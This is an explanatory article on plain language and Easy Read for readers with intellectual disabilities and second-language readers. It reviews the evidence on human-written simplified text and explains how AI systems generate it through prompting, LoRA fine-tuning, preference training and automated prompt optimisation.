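# AI-generated simplified text: does it serve readers with learning disabilities and non-native speakers fairly?

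## What is simplified text, and who needs it?

Simplified text is a rewritten version of a document for people who find the original hard to read. Its two main forms are plain language, which is clear writing for the general public, and Easy Read, which uses very short sentences and common words, usually with a picture beside each sentence. Easy Read is mainly for people with intellectual disabilities (lifelong impairments of general learning and reasoning). It is called "easy-to-read" in some countries, and the German equivalent is Leichte Sprache. Public bodies and charities publish letters, health leaflets and summaries of laws in plain language and Easy Read. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these documents, but large language models (AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and write on instruction) can now draft an Easy Read version in seconds. Computer scientists call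 this task automatic text simplification, which means making a text easier to understand while keeping its meaning.

Simplifying a text without changing its meaning is hard, even for people. Article 14 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty, protects disabled people from detention. Its first paragraph is one sentence of sixty words, and the last fourteen state the rule about disability. Those fourteen words appear below beside two versions by human writers. The plain language version comes from *United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2020), a plain English guide to the treaty, and the Easy Read version comes from a British edition.

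| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "the existence of a disability shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty" |
| Plain language | Nobody may be "imprisoned or held somewhere only because they have a disability." |
| Easy Read | "Disabled people should not be locked up just because they are disabled" and then, in the same sentence, "but only if the law says so for other reasons." |

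The vocabulary changes most. Abstract nouns ("existence", "deprivation", "liberty") are replaced by things that happen to a person, who is first "imprisoned or held" and then "locked up". Sentence length does not follow the expected pattern, because the Easy Read writer added an exception at the end, which brought the sentence to 22 words. Easy Read typically shortens sentences but often makes the whole text longer. *Writing Easy Read Content* (2025), a US training document, shows this by telling the same short story in plain language and in Easy Read. The plain-language version, about a farmer and his stolen cow, has 22 words in two sentences. The Easy Read version has 27 words in four, and changes "their cow" to the cow of "Jack's family" so that readers don't have to work out whose cow it was.

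The three versions of Article 14 also differ in meaning. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017), which includes official guidelines on the article, describes how it was drafted. Negotiators discussed at length whether the ban should cover only detention "solely" or "exclusively" on grounds of disability. States opposed the qualifier because it could let a government detain somebody for a disability combined with another reason, such as a supposed danger to others. The treaty therefore omits it, and the committee reads the ban as applying even when a government gives additional reasons. The simplified versions put the qualifier back with "only" and "just", so a person whom a hospital holds as "disabled and dangerous" would not learn from either one that the treaty forbids this.

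Human Rights. YES!'s *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (Plain-Language Version)* avoids the mistake in simple language. It states that people must not lose their liberty "because they have a disability or in any illegal way", without the word "only". The mistake is a distortion, which means that information survives simplification but its meaning changes. Content loss means that information in the original is missing from the simplified text. For example, the treaty forbids arbitrary as well as unlawful detention, but the Easy Read wording does not mention arbitrariness. An unsupported addition is information that the original neither contains nor implies.

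### Where the formats come from and what their rules require

Easy Read grew out of self-advocacy, the movement in which people with intellectual disabilities speak and campaign for themselves. Wilson, Irvine and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, trace its rise to groups in the late 20th century that wanted users to lead in creating the content. It also became a business, with paid translators and picture libraries. Whether it improves understanding is contested.

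The best-known European rules are Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2010), which came out of an adult education project. They exist in many languages, with a checklist and a logo that writers may use only if their text follows the guidelines in full. Autism-Europe's *Making Communications Easy to read* (2018) condenses them, advising writers to prefer the active voice, give each sentence one subject, group information by topic, and repeat what matters.

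*What is Easy Read?* (2025), from AbilityNet, a British charity that helps disabled people use technology, recommends type of 16 points or more, pictures on the left with text on the right, and a limit of 16 pages, preferably 8. It also advises writers to put hard words in bold, explain them at once, and use "most" or "few" instead of percentages. In the United States, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's guide, *One Idea Per Line*, sets a target of 10 to 15 words per sentence, a picture for each sentence, and a list of "Words to Know" at the front. The German network for Leichte Sprache asks writers to split long compound words with hyphens and to avoid the genitive and the subjunctive, which cause few problems in English. It also wants people with intellectual disabilities to check each text.

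These rule books agree on short sentences, familiar words and clear layout, but on little else. Wilson and colleagues counted 20 different guidance documents across the 29 studies in their review and found no consensus on the essential criteria. Some disagreements are trivial. The European Union's *Easy to read guidelines* (2026) specify a white background and at most 20 pages, while AbilityNet notes that some people read better on pale yellow or pink.

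The disagreement about how much to include matters far more. *One Idea Per Line* requires writers to keep all the information in the original and explain it differently, even for something like the US federal budget. AbilityNet tells writers to pick out the important messages and leave out the rest. An American editor may therefore see content loss where a British editor sees good editing, and scoring a simplified text for completeness favours the American approach. Additions raise a similar difficulty. An Easy Read text on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, may have to begin by explaining what health insurance is, because its readers need that explanation and the original does not give it.

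Under the international standard ISO 24495-1, published in June 2023, a text is in plain language if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find and use it. The standard's introduction distinguishes this from "easy language", which is for people who have difficulty with reading comprehension because of a health condition, limited fluency or another cause. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Plain Language Concepts to Consider*, a US guide, recommends icons, type of at least 14 points, one idea per sentence and a sixth-grade reading level or lower, which is effectively Easy Read under another name. AbilityNet places the formats on a spectrum, with Easy Read at one end, standard text at the other and plain language in between. The label on a document, or in an instruction to a language model, is therefore a poor guide to how simple the text will be.

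### Reading grades, comprehension and perceived ease

Many writers check their work with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which turns sentence length and word length into a US school grade:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

On its own, the treaty clause has 14 words and 27 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.46 + 22.76 − 15.59 = 12.6, roughly the final year of an American high school. The plain language sentence, which opens with "No-one is to be" in the guide, also has 14 words but only 24 syllables, so its grade is 5.46 + 20.23 − 15.59 = 10.1. The whole Easy Read sentence, with 22 words and 31 syllables, scores 9.6. With a full stop after "disabled", the part before it would score 6.8. The treaty's complete sixty-word sentence scores about 29.

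None of these versions reaches the third- to fifth-grade reading level that the Autistic Self Advocacy Network aims for. According to *One Idea Per Line*, the network's editors make an allowance for terms they have already defined, such as "budget resolution". They replace each one with a short placeholder, preferably the name of a fruit, before checking the text's grade level.

The formula is based solely on length, which is one of several weaknesses that matter when researchers use it to judge software. Its score does not reflect that "only" reverses a decision of the treaty's negotiators. Deleting the word from the plain language version would make that sentence more accurate and also lower its grade to 9.4.

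Comprehension is what a reader has understood. Researchers can measure it by asking questions about the text, asking for a retelling, or setting a task that depends on the information. Perceived ease is how easy the reader says the text was. The two can differ. Somebody might rate the Easy Read sentence on detention as very easy and then answer "yes" when asked whether the treaty lets a hospital hold a person for being disabled and dangerous. That reader would have understood the sentence correctly but still have the wrong idea of the law.

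### Who the readers are

*A general approach to cognitive accessibility*, a guide from the European resource centre AccessibleEU, defines intellectual disability as significant limitations in intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour (the practical and social skills of daily life) that begin before the age of 22. Wilson and colleagues report that 60% to 90% of people with intellectual disabilities have difficulty understanding and using language, and that up to 95% have reduced literacy. They often have trouble with several parts of reading at once: turning letters into words, knowing the words, and following the grammar. Many have also never had a clear explanation of things that official writers assume readers know. Some cannot read Easy Read either, and need audio, video or a person to go through it with them.

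"Learning disability" means different things in the UK and the US. In the UK it is the everyday term for intellectual disability, and AbilityNet puts the number of people who have one at 1.5 million. In the US it means a specific difficulty, such as dyslexia, in a person without a general intellectual impairment. British writers usually call dyslexia a "learning difficulty", and Wilson and colleagues excluded it from their review under that name. An American study of students with learning disabilities and a British study of adults with learning disabilities therefore usually test different groups, but a careless reader can easily cite one as support for the other.

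Dyslexia makes it harder to read the words themselves. Long or unfamiliar words take time and effort, and a crowded page makes things worse, but many dyslexic people follow the same text without trouble when somebody reads it aloud, so they don't need the ideas simplified. Even so, one dyslexic reader quoted by AbilityNet likes to have meeting agendas and minutes in Easy Read.

Autistic readers vary more than any other group here. Some read exceptionally well, and some also have an intellectual disability. Many read words accurately but have trouble with what a text doesn't state outright, such as hints, figures of speech, and reasons the writer expected readers to supply.

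Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. It can severely disrupt grammar while leaving knowledge and judgement largely intact. Autism-Europe gives the example "The boy was seen by the girl". A person who catches the nouns and the verb but misses "was" and "by" will conclude that the boy did the seeing. "The girl saw the boy" avoids the problem because the word order matches the order of the event. In dementia, memory is often the obstacle. By the time "she" appears in the fourth sentence, the reader may have forgotten the name in the first. A leaflet they could follow in spring may also be too hard by autumn.

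People who became deaf before they learned to speak have never fully heard the language they read, such as English or German. Many think and talk in a sign language with a different grammar. Gaps in their vocabulary and grasp of sentence structure in the written language are common, so their needs can resemble those of foreign-language readers.

Second-language readers may know the subject of a leaflet better than its author does. A doctor who has just moved to Germany, for example, understands what a blood test is but lacks the German for it. Language teachers describe such readers with the CEFR, the Council of Europe's scale of six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). At A2 a person can find specific information in simple everyday texts such as timetables and menus, and at B1 they can follow straightforward factual writing on familiar topics. Publishers often place Easy Read around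 A1 or A2 and plain language around B1. But the scale describes people learning an additional language, so it is a poor fit for a native speaker with an intellectual disability, who may chat fluently but be unable to follow a sentence that begins with "unless".

### When readers' needs conflict

AbilityNet suggests that Easy Read can also help people who speak English as a second language, people with memory problems and people in a hurry. It often will, but a feature that helps one reader can hinder another. Repetition helps a person with dementia follow the text, but it gives a dyslexic reader more to decode. Pictures can convey the message to somebody who cannot read at all, but they can make a tax letter look like a children's book to an adult who reads fluently in Arabic or Polish, and a busy photograph may distract another reader from the text altogether.

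Readers' needs also conflict over vocabulary, though less obviously. "Locked up" is easier than "imprisoned" for most native speakers, but a Spanish speaker at A2 may recognise *prisión* in "imprisoned" and not understand what "up" means in "locked up". Replacing "12%" with "few" spares some readers a number they cannot use but removes information that others could use. Easy Read writers disagree even about bulleted lists. *One Idea Per Line* favours them because they separate ideas, but acknowledges that others avoid them because long lists are hard to follow.

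In such conflicts, *Plain language* gives priority to the needs of the primary audience. This rule works for a tax form, whose primary audience is the taxpayer. It works less well for an Easy Read page that a council offers to everyone who struggles with the ordinary version, unless the council decides who the page is for or publishes more than one Easy Read version.

Writers can find out what a particular audience needs by making the text with them. In co-production, target readers take part from the first plan to the finished document and help decide both its content and its wording. Asking a panel to check a nearly finished draft involves readers much less. The panel can point out an unclear sentence, but it can't notice that a clear one misstates a treaty its members have never seen. Some texts are fully co-produced. *We want to understand the world we live in*, by Šveřepa and El Amrani,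 describes people with intellectual disabilities who work as editors of easy-to-read texts, and El Amrani has edited such texts at Inclusion Europe for more than 15 years.

Simplified health care texts are rarely co-produced with people with intellectual disabilities, at least in the published record. Of the 24 studies in which Wilson and colleagues found some account of quality checks, 13 involved people with intellectual disabilities in writing or reviewing, and only three described co-production from beginning to end. Wilson and colleagues found no empirical evidence that co-production improves the texts, but they defend it on moral grounds, as a matter of respect for the people who have to use them.

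## How well does Easy Read written by people work?

British health services have used Easy Read for about two decades, and there is still no good evidence that people with intellectual disabilities learn more from it than from ordinary text. This matters for judging AI because AI-written versions are usually judged by how closely they resemble human ones.

Wilson and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of Easy Read health information, published between 2006 and October 2024. Twenty-six came from the UK. The number of participants with intellectual disabilities ranged from 2 to 60, with a median of 7. Twenty-two studies had no baseline measure or control group and recruited whoever was easiest to reach. All the studies reported some benefit, but none showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge, or a change in behaviour, that the researchers could attribute to the text itself.

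Only four of them measured knowledge by experiment. In a pilot by Dam and colleagues (2022), participants who had help with the text answered every question correctly, but nobody had checked what they knew beforehand. A randomised study from 2018, whose first author is also named Wilson, did check, and found significant gains in knowledge and skills, with the knowledge gains lasting six months. However, support people were present during the study and afterwards, so the gains may have come from them. Rowlands (2015) found that people gave more correct answers after reading Easy Read on their own, and did better still when somebody talked it through with them. A trial by Buell and colleagues was the best controlled of the four and found no significant effect.

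*Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016), an earlier review of 42 papers on health leaflets and other adapted information, reached much the same conclusion. Clinicians writing about their own leaflets were overwhelmingly positive, but Chinn and Homeyard point out that busy practitioners are unlikely to write up a leaflet that nobody liked. People with intellectual disabilities had more mixed opinions of leaflets made by others, and some complained of ambiguous pictures or of text that was too hard even for competent readers. Seven experiments measured understanding of adapted and unadapted versions, and only one found an advantage for the adapted version. Better readers tended to do better with either version, and adaptation did little for those who struggled most. The benefit was smaller in the stricter studies, which is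 a bad sign for any intervention, though those studies were few and tested very different adaptations.

### The Buell trial

*An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell, Langdon and colleagues, 2020) tested 60 adults with intellectual disabilities at day services in the east of England. Their average reading age was about seven and their average vocabulary age was about nine. The researchers excluded twelve other volunteers who could not manage the easiest passage of the reading test, so the results do not cover people who cannot read at all.

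The team wrote two texts about food and health, each about 280 words long, with the same layout and nearly the same pictures. They modelled one on the simplest of about forty Easy Read texts from England's Department of Health and the other on the most complex. The simple text had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4 (age eight or nine), and the complex one had a grade of 14 (university level).

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 15, balanced for reading ability. Two groups read the simple text and two read the complex one. With each text, one group had a support person, who followed a script to summarise the topic, clarify each page, give an example of a question, and predict what might happen next. The other group received encouragement but no explanation. All participants could have help with reading words aloud. They then answered eight questions, which ranged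 from "What foods give you energy?" to what somebody with a broken arm should eat. The table shows each group's mean score out of 28.

| | Simple text | Complex text |
|---|---|---|
| With support person | 16.8 | 12.9 |
| Without support person | 14.1 | 14.7 |

Overall, readers of the simple text scored about 1.7 points higher than readers of the complex text (p = 0.21), and those with support scored 0.4 points higher than those without (p = 0.77). Neither difference was statistically significant. The participants' language ability mattered much more: vocabulary alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, and reading comprehension alone for 34%. After adjusting for vocabulary, the researchers found one significant difference between groups: among readers with support, those with the simple text did better than those with the complex one. Buell and colleagues suggest that when a hard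 text already overloads a reader, an explanation may just add more to process.

The trial is weaker evidence against simple wording than its headline result suggests. The confidence interval for the simple text runs from about 1 point worse to 4.3 points better, so a useful gain is still possible. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of f = 0.56, and statisticians usually call 0.4 large. The topic may also have hidden a difference. People with a reading age of seven got just over half marks on a university-level text with no explanation, which suggests that many already knew a good deal about food. No group answered the questions without reading anything, so we can't tell how much anybody learned. The researcher who ran the tests also knew which version each person had received.

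The result for the support person is harder to interpret, because that person followed a fixed script. Good supporters explain abstract words, draw examples from the reader's life and repeat things when needed. The trial's participants mostly listened passively, whereas earlier successful programmes using the same teaching method relied on repeated conversation. Wilson and colleagues found 16 studies in which people with intellectual disabilities described a supporter's help as beneficial, and three in which they said that Easy Read was not enough without it.

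Support can also do harm. In 17% of cases in Rowlands' study, talking the text through lowered the reader's score. Chinn and Homeyard describe supporters who used health leaflets to press for the approved choice instead of setting out the options, or who skipped parts they found upsetting. Evidence about Easy Read leaflets read alone therefore doesn't carry over to leaflets read with a nurse or relative, or vice versa.

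### How easy the documents are

Much Easy Read is not very easy to read, which may be one reason for the disappointing results. Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting a target reading age of 8 for people with intellectual disabilities, but two analyses found that existing Easy Read health documents averaged 13 to 14. Both analyses came from Buell's team and used Department of Health documents from 2012 or earlier, so they amount to a single, rather old body of evidence. Others found similar problems. Yaneva and colleagues accepted texts with a reading age of up to 13 or 14 and still had to exclude 5% of the supposedly Easy Read material they collected. Rowlands measured two samples at undergraduate level. Only one resource in the review, made for people about to visit a genetics clinic, reached a reading age of 8.

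In 16 of the 29 publications, researchers judged materials unfit because they weren't accessible enough. A high reading age was a common reason. Others were inaccuracies, missing information, poor presentation, and messages that were biased or mainly urged patients to comply. An experiment that uses documents like these can't show how well good Easy Read works.

Buell, Pounds and colleagues (2024), in *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities*, examined how simplifying official texts changes their language. They compared 35 Department of Health Easy Read texts with the ordinary versions. The Easy Read texts had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8, against 13 for the originals. (The complex text in the trial, at grade 14, was about as hard as ordinary official prose, so the trial came close to comparing Easy Read wording with normal wording.) The team then analysed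 five pairs line by line: the two easiest Easy Read texts, the two hardest, and the one in the middle.

The easiest pair was a leaflet about questions to ask a doctor. Both versions had a grade of 4.8, so the Easy Read version was no simpler by this measure. The ordinary version advises patients to write down their symptoms and bring their medicines, but the Easy Read passage leaves this out. The ordinary version also mentions letters about the patient and adds "you are entitled to see these". The Easy Read version has the patient say "I would like to see copies of these", which presents seeing the letters as a request rather than a right.

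A guide to personal health budgets, which let patients decide how to spend money on their own care, differs in tone between its ordinary and Easy Read versions. The ordinary version introduces a care plan that "helps you decide your health and wellbeing goals", while the Easy Read passage begins "You must spend the money on things in your care plan". The ordinary version also lists what the money cannot buy, such as alcohol, tobacco and emergency care. The Easy Read passage omits this list, so its readers learn that there are rules but not what they are.

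All five Easy Read texts used "must" and "have to" more often than the originals, and they were less coherent, with more repetition and fewer explanations. Some read like lists. Buell, Pounds and colleagues argue that this language presents people with intellectual disabilities as dependent and gives them too little detail to make decisions. Their criticism of "must" is debatable, because a blunt statement of who has the final say may serve the reader better than a polite one. For example, the budget guide says that the local NHS team must agree to the spending, whereas the original refers to a budget "planned and agreed" with the team. The missing information is harder to defend. Five pairs of texts are too few to show how common these omissions are, but they show that human writers also leave out information, so it would be unfair to treat every omission in an AI version as a fault specific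 to AI.

### Repetition, pictures and symbols

Researchers have also tested some of the features that the rule books recommend. Fajardo and colleagues (2014) found that students with intellectual disabilities understood easy-to-read texts less well when the texts repeated more nouns and verbs. Department of Health guidance had advised that "repetition is better than variety". Buell, Langdon and colleagues think that the extra effort of reading the repeated words may outweigh any gain in understanding. The finding does not rule out repeating an important message at the end of a leaflet, which is different from using the same noun in every sentence.

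In an earlier study, Fajardo's team found that familiar connecting words such as "because", "so" and "but" helped readers draw inferences, while using more common words made no significant difference to understanding. The first result suggests a drawback to the rule of one idea per sentence. A writer who splits "The clinic is closed because the nurse is ill" into two sentences may drop "because", leaving the reader to infer the connection.

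Pictures are the most recognisable feature of Easy Read, but a 2016 review by Sutherland and Isherwood found a lack of evidence that they increase understanding. Hurtado and colleagues (2014) showed that pictures can make reading harder work in some conditions.

Symbols are small standard drawings that stand for individual words, and studies of them conflict. The only favourable experiment in Chinn and Homeyard's review was a 2007 study of symbols by Jones and colleagues. Poncelas and Murphy tested symbols in the same year and found no overall advantage. *Symbolated texts as an assistive technology* (Benson-Goldberg, 2025) is the latest study. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, it found that adults who read stories with symbols above the main nouns and verbs understood less and took longer than those who read plain text. The results may conflict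 because a symbol helps readers who can't read the word and distracts those who can. If so, the average for a mixed group could show either a benefit or a harm.

### The case for Easy Read

Supporters of Easy Read can reasonably reply that people with intellectual disabilities helped to create the format, and that many of them say it helps. In the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, participants and health staff described better understanding, more confidence, greater independence and more say in decisions. Some staff also reported that more people came to appointments. Weak studies with a median of seven participants cannot show that a format works, but they cannot show that it fails either. Chinn and Homeyard add that it is also hard to link written health information to changes in behaviour in the general population, so ordinary leaflets may fail the same test.

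Easy Read also has benefits that a comprehension test would miss. *How do Australian mental health services use easy read* (Newman, Fisher and Trollor, 2023) found that simple text and pictures gave patients and the people who supported them a shared vocabulary. One woman described how Easy Read instructions helped her to manage her medication when she travelled abroad. The study also found that some mainstream hospital wards mostly used Easy Read to explain routines and keep patients calm, and staff there noticed more compliance. Staff reports like these need care, because more compliance may be good for a ward without meaning that patients understood their treatment or had any choice about it.

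Reports of confidence and independence are good evidence that people want Easy Read and find it useful in dealing with services, but poor evidence of how well they understand it. Not all the reports are favourable. In three studies, some people did not engage with the materials, and participants in one of them said the leaflets belonged "in the bin".

Two recent projects aim to make Easy Read more consistent. In January 2026 Photosymbols, a British company that specialises in pictures for Easy Read, published a standard that it describes as evidence-based. The standard draws on the Newton Project, which involved more than 100 people with learning disabilities from over 20 self-advocacy organisations. No study in the Wilson review had as many participants. It is unclear who designed and ran the project, and whether outsiders can see its data. Without the texts, questions and scores, nobody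 else can tell whether participants understood the recommended style better or simply preferred it. Photosymbols also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it has launched EasyMaker, an AI tool that turns documents into Easy Read in minutes (THIIS, *AI-powered reading tool created in collaboration with people with learning disabilities launches*).

The other project is a working group of more than 50 people from over 30 organisations. It began in 2024 and has been testing its draft with Easy Read users since September 2025. According to Disability Equality Scotland's *UK Easy Read Standards*, the group planned to publish the result in October 2026 and aims to represent "the most usual way of doing things". Common practices are not necessarily effective, and the rule about repetition may be an example. But an agreed format would let researchers test one kind of Easy Read, whereas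 studies so far have tested dozens.

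## How does an AI system produce simplified text?

Simplification software learns from texts that people have simplified, from the rules they follow, or from their opinions of the results. Little of any of these exists for Easy Read, and developers have spent much of their effort working around the shortage.

### Learning from pairs of hard and easy texts

The simplification programs of the late 1990s followed hand-written rules for swapping words and splitting sentences. Later systems treated the task as translation, for example from ordinary German into easy German. Developers show a model thousands of sentences, each paired with a human simplification, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it tends to produce the human version.

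Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, started from 13,122 such pairs in German from the Austrian Press Agency. The harder sentences come from news articles at CEFR level B1 and the easier ones from versions at A2. A model trained on these pairs learns to simplify German that is already fairly easy, with no examples as hard as a tax letter.

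Some pairs also train the model to make up details. In one, the hard sentence means "But there are big differences" and the easy one means "Not every vanilla ice cream contains the same amount of air." The writer took the ice cream from elsewhere in the article, but the model is given only these two sentences. The team removed 591 pairs whose meanings were too far apart. It also removed 2,322 that were nearly identical, since they would have made the model's simplifications less varied. For English, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) provides pairs of standard and Easy Read sentences with labels for six simplification strategies, which record both how and why the writer changed each sentence.

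### Prompting with Easy Read rules

A large language model can simplify text without special training on pairs of hard and easy texts, because its general training already included a great deal of both. The developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, and may add Easy Read rules and a few examples.

*CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego, 2025) describes the trial and error involved in getting a model to simplify text. The team entered a competition to rewrite Spanish municipal news in plain language and Easy Read, using two very small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Given only a basic instruction, Llama got dates wrong, wrote in the first person, and changed "2000 people" to "many people". The team counted this last change as a factual error, but it is close to AbilityNet's advice to replace percentages with words like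 "most". Someone who includes Easy Read rules in a prompt may therefore be asking for changes they later mark as mistakes.

Rules and examples helped, but Llama still sometimes returned the original text unchanged, answered in English, or returned one of the examples as its answer. Gemma followed the instructions better, especially in Spanish, and came second in the Easy Read task with a similarity score of 71%, against the winner's 72%. That score measures similarity to a human version and ignores line breaks and layout, which are very important in Easy Read.

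Including examples in the prompt can greatly change the length of simplified text. *Facilitating Cognitive Accessibility with LLMs* reports a test in which Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, rewrote French election manifestos in Easy Read. Without examples, its versions averaged about four times the length of the originals. When the researchers added similar French Easy Read passages to the prompt, its versions were 11% shorter than the originals, while human-written versions were 29% shorter.

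Larger models follow instructions far more reliably than smaller ones, but someone still has to decide what the instructions should be. Simplification guidelines differ on whether to keep all the information or only the main messages, so whoever writes the prompt makes that choice for every document the system handles.

### Google's loop: generate, score, revise

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, handed the trial and error to the models themselves. Their system, built on Google's Gemini models, simplifies expert writing for the general public and does not aim at Easy Read. It works in rounds:

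1. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites a set of 123 short texts, about 62 words each on average, using the current prompt.
2. Gemini Ultra gives each rewrite a whole-number readability score from 1 to 10.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro splits each original into separate claims, looks for each claim in the rewrite, and lists anything in the rewrite that matches no claim. It then labels the errors.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro also writes an improved prompt, and the next round begins.

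The researchers stopped the loop after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off. They picked the final prompt by hand from the best ones, added four examples, and later tried the system on 4,563 adults.

Each error has a weight. The system adds up the weights of the errors in a text and divides the total by 10 to get the text's error score. A prompt's score is its average readability minus its average error score.

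| Error | Weight | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim missing | 2 | 0.2 |
| Detail lost | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nuance or connotation lost | 2 | 0.2 |
| False information added | 4 | 0.4 |
| Off-topic information added | 1 | 0.1 |
| Claim no longer factual | 4 | 0.4 |
| Claim seriously distorted | 3 | 0.3 |
| Claim slightly distorted | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take a tablet twice a day, avoid alcohol, and phone the clinic if they get a rash. One prompt produces a rewrite with all three instructions and a readability score of 7, so its total is 7.0. Another produces a rewrite that omits the rash instruction but scores 8 for readability. Its total is 8 − 2/10 = 7.8, which is higher. It would still score higher if it also omitted the alcohol instruction (7.6), or if it kept all three instructions but got two wrong (7.2). By the paper's description, five missing claims cancel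 out one point of readability, and a 62-word text may not contain many more than five claims.

In practice, the averaging softens this, because a prompt that regularly dropped claims would lose points on many texts. The researchers could also reject a careless prompt at the end. Still, they chose the weights by judging for themselves how serious each kind of error was, and a missing claim has the same weight whether it is a warning about a rash or the clinic's opening hours. The "only" that simplified versions of Article 14 put back into the treaty would lower the score by 0.3 or 0.4.

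### Fine-tuning on Easy Read: the ETR-fr dataset

Fine-tuning means training a general model further on a small, specialised collection of texts. Hardly any such collections exist for Easy Read. When Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues surveyed the field for *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments* (2025), the public version of one Spanish collection consisted of three documents whose pages did not line up with the originals.

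Researchers built the ETR-fr dataset from eleven French children's books, including *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, whose publisher follows the European Easy Read guidelines. Each book prints the original on the left-hand page and the Easy Read version on the right, which gave the researchers 523 matching pairs. The original pages average 103 words and the Easy Read pages 46. The researchers trained models on 399 pairs, used 71 to choose settings, and tested on 53 from two books not used in the other sets. They also tested the models on 33 paragraphs from the 2022 presidential manifestos, which candidates in France must now submit in Easy Read too.

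With so few examples, retraining a whole model works badly. The team mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small correction to it. A language model consists largely of matrices, each of which turns an input x into an output h. LoRA changes the calculation to

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

where W₀ is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and A and B are two thin matrices that the training adjusts. The number r sets how thin they are, and α scales the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 16, A and B together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

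On the unseen books, a small French model called mBARThez scored 33 out of 100 for words shared with the human Easy Read version when the team trained it with LoRA, and 16 when they retrained all its parameters. The much larger Mistral-7B scored 31 with LoRA. On the manifestos, mBARThez scored 38 and Mistral-7B scored 33.

Ledoyen and colleagues then had three trained master's students in language studies judge 20 book passages and 10 manifesto paragraphs from each of the two best models. The team took 28 of the most important questions from the 57-question checklist that comes with the European guidelines. These covered the choice of information, sentence construction and choice of words, and the students answered each with yes or no. Eight more questions, scored from 0 to 4, covered general qualities such as fluency, grammar and coherence.

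On the books, Mistral did better on the choice of information and words, and mBARThez on sentence construction. On the manifestos, mBARThez led on the choice of information, fluency and overall quality, and the two were about level on sentence construction and choice of words. Ledoyen and colleagues concluded that Mistral had adapted too closely to the children's books. But agreement between the raters was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so these rankings are very weak evidence. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the number of the checklist's questions and their abstract wording. The same checklist decides which human-written texts may carry the European Easy Read logo. If three trained raters can't agree on whether a text follows it, a claim of compliance depends heavily on who checked the text.

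*Facilitating Cognitive Accessibility with LLMs* describes an attempt to make up for the small dataset by also training on 296,402 pairs of simplified sentences and 24,401 news summaries. Automatic scores improved on the books, but ten human raters found no clear advantage. Seven of them were language-technology researchers and three were linguists, so no target readers took part. The best system for the books, fine-tuned on ETR-fr alone, met 91% of the guideline criteria. The style learned from the books apparently doesn't carry over well to the manifestos, where the best method was to put examples in the prompt without fine-tuning the model. Its texts met 80% of the criteria, and raters gave them 3.76 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.62 for texts from the model trained on all three collections.

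Spanish results also suggest that fine-tuning on a small Easy Read collection helps less than using a bigger model. Ayesh and colleagues describe an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,941 sentence pairs. An untuned model ten times the size did better, even though it had to translate the text into English, simplify it, and translate it back.

### Training on readers' preferences

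The pairs and the rules come mostly from professionals. In preference training, a reader sees two simplified versions of a sentence and picks one, and the model learns from the choice. Gao and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023. For an original sentence x, a chosen version w and a rejected version l, training reduces the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

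loss = −log σ( β × log[P(w|x) / R(w|x)] − β × log[P(l|x) / R(l|x)] )

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a version, and R is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this training assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and Gao and colleagues set it to 0.1.

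At the start P equals R, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then makes the chosen version twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the expression in the brackets becomes 0.1 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.139, σ rises to 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. If a reader picks one version and later picks the other, the two choices push the model in opposite directions and cancel out.

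Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the Austrian news pairs and generated many versions of 8,000 sentences. Thirteen fluent German speakers then paired differing versions of the same sentence. The readers, 15 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, saw the pairs on a tablet without the original sentence and pressed a button meaning "I understand this text better" under one of the two versions. Four simplification experts did the same task, two of them with the original in view. Each group judged 3,009 pairs, giving 6,018 preferences in total.

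Some pairs appeared twice to test whether people chose the same version again. On a scale where 0 is chance, the experts' consistency scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. Seven of the ten readers with results scored within 0.07 of zero, and the highest scored 0.30. The readers also picked the left-hand text only 37% of the time, although the versions were placed at random, so something other than the wording influenced many choices.

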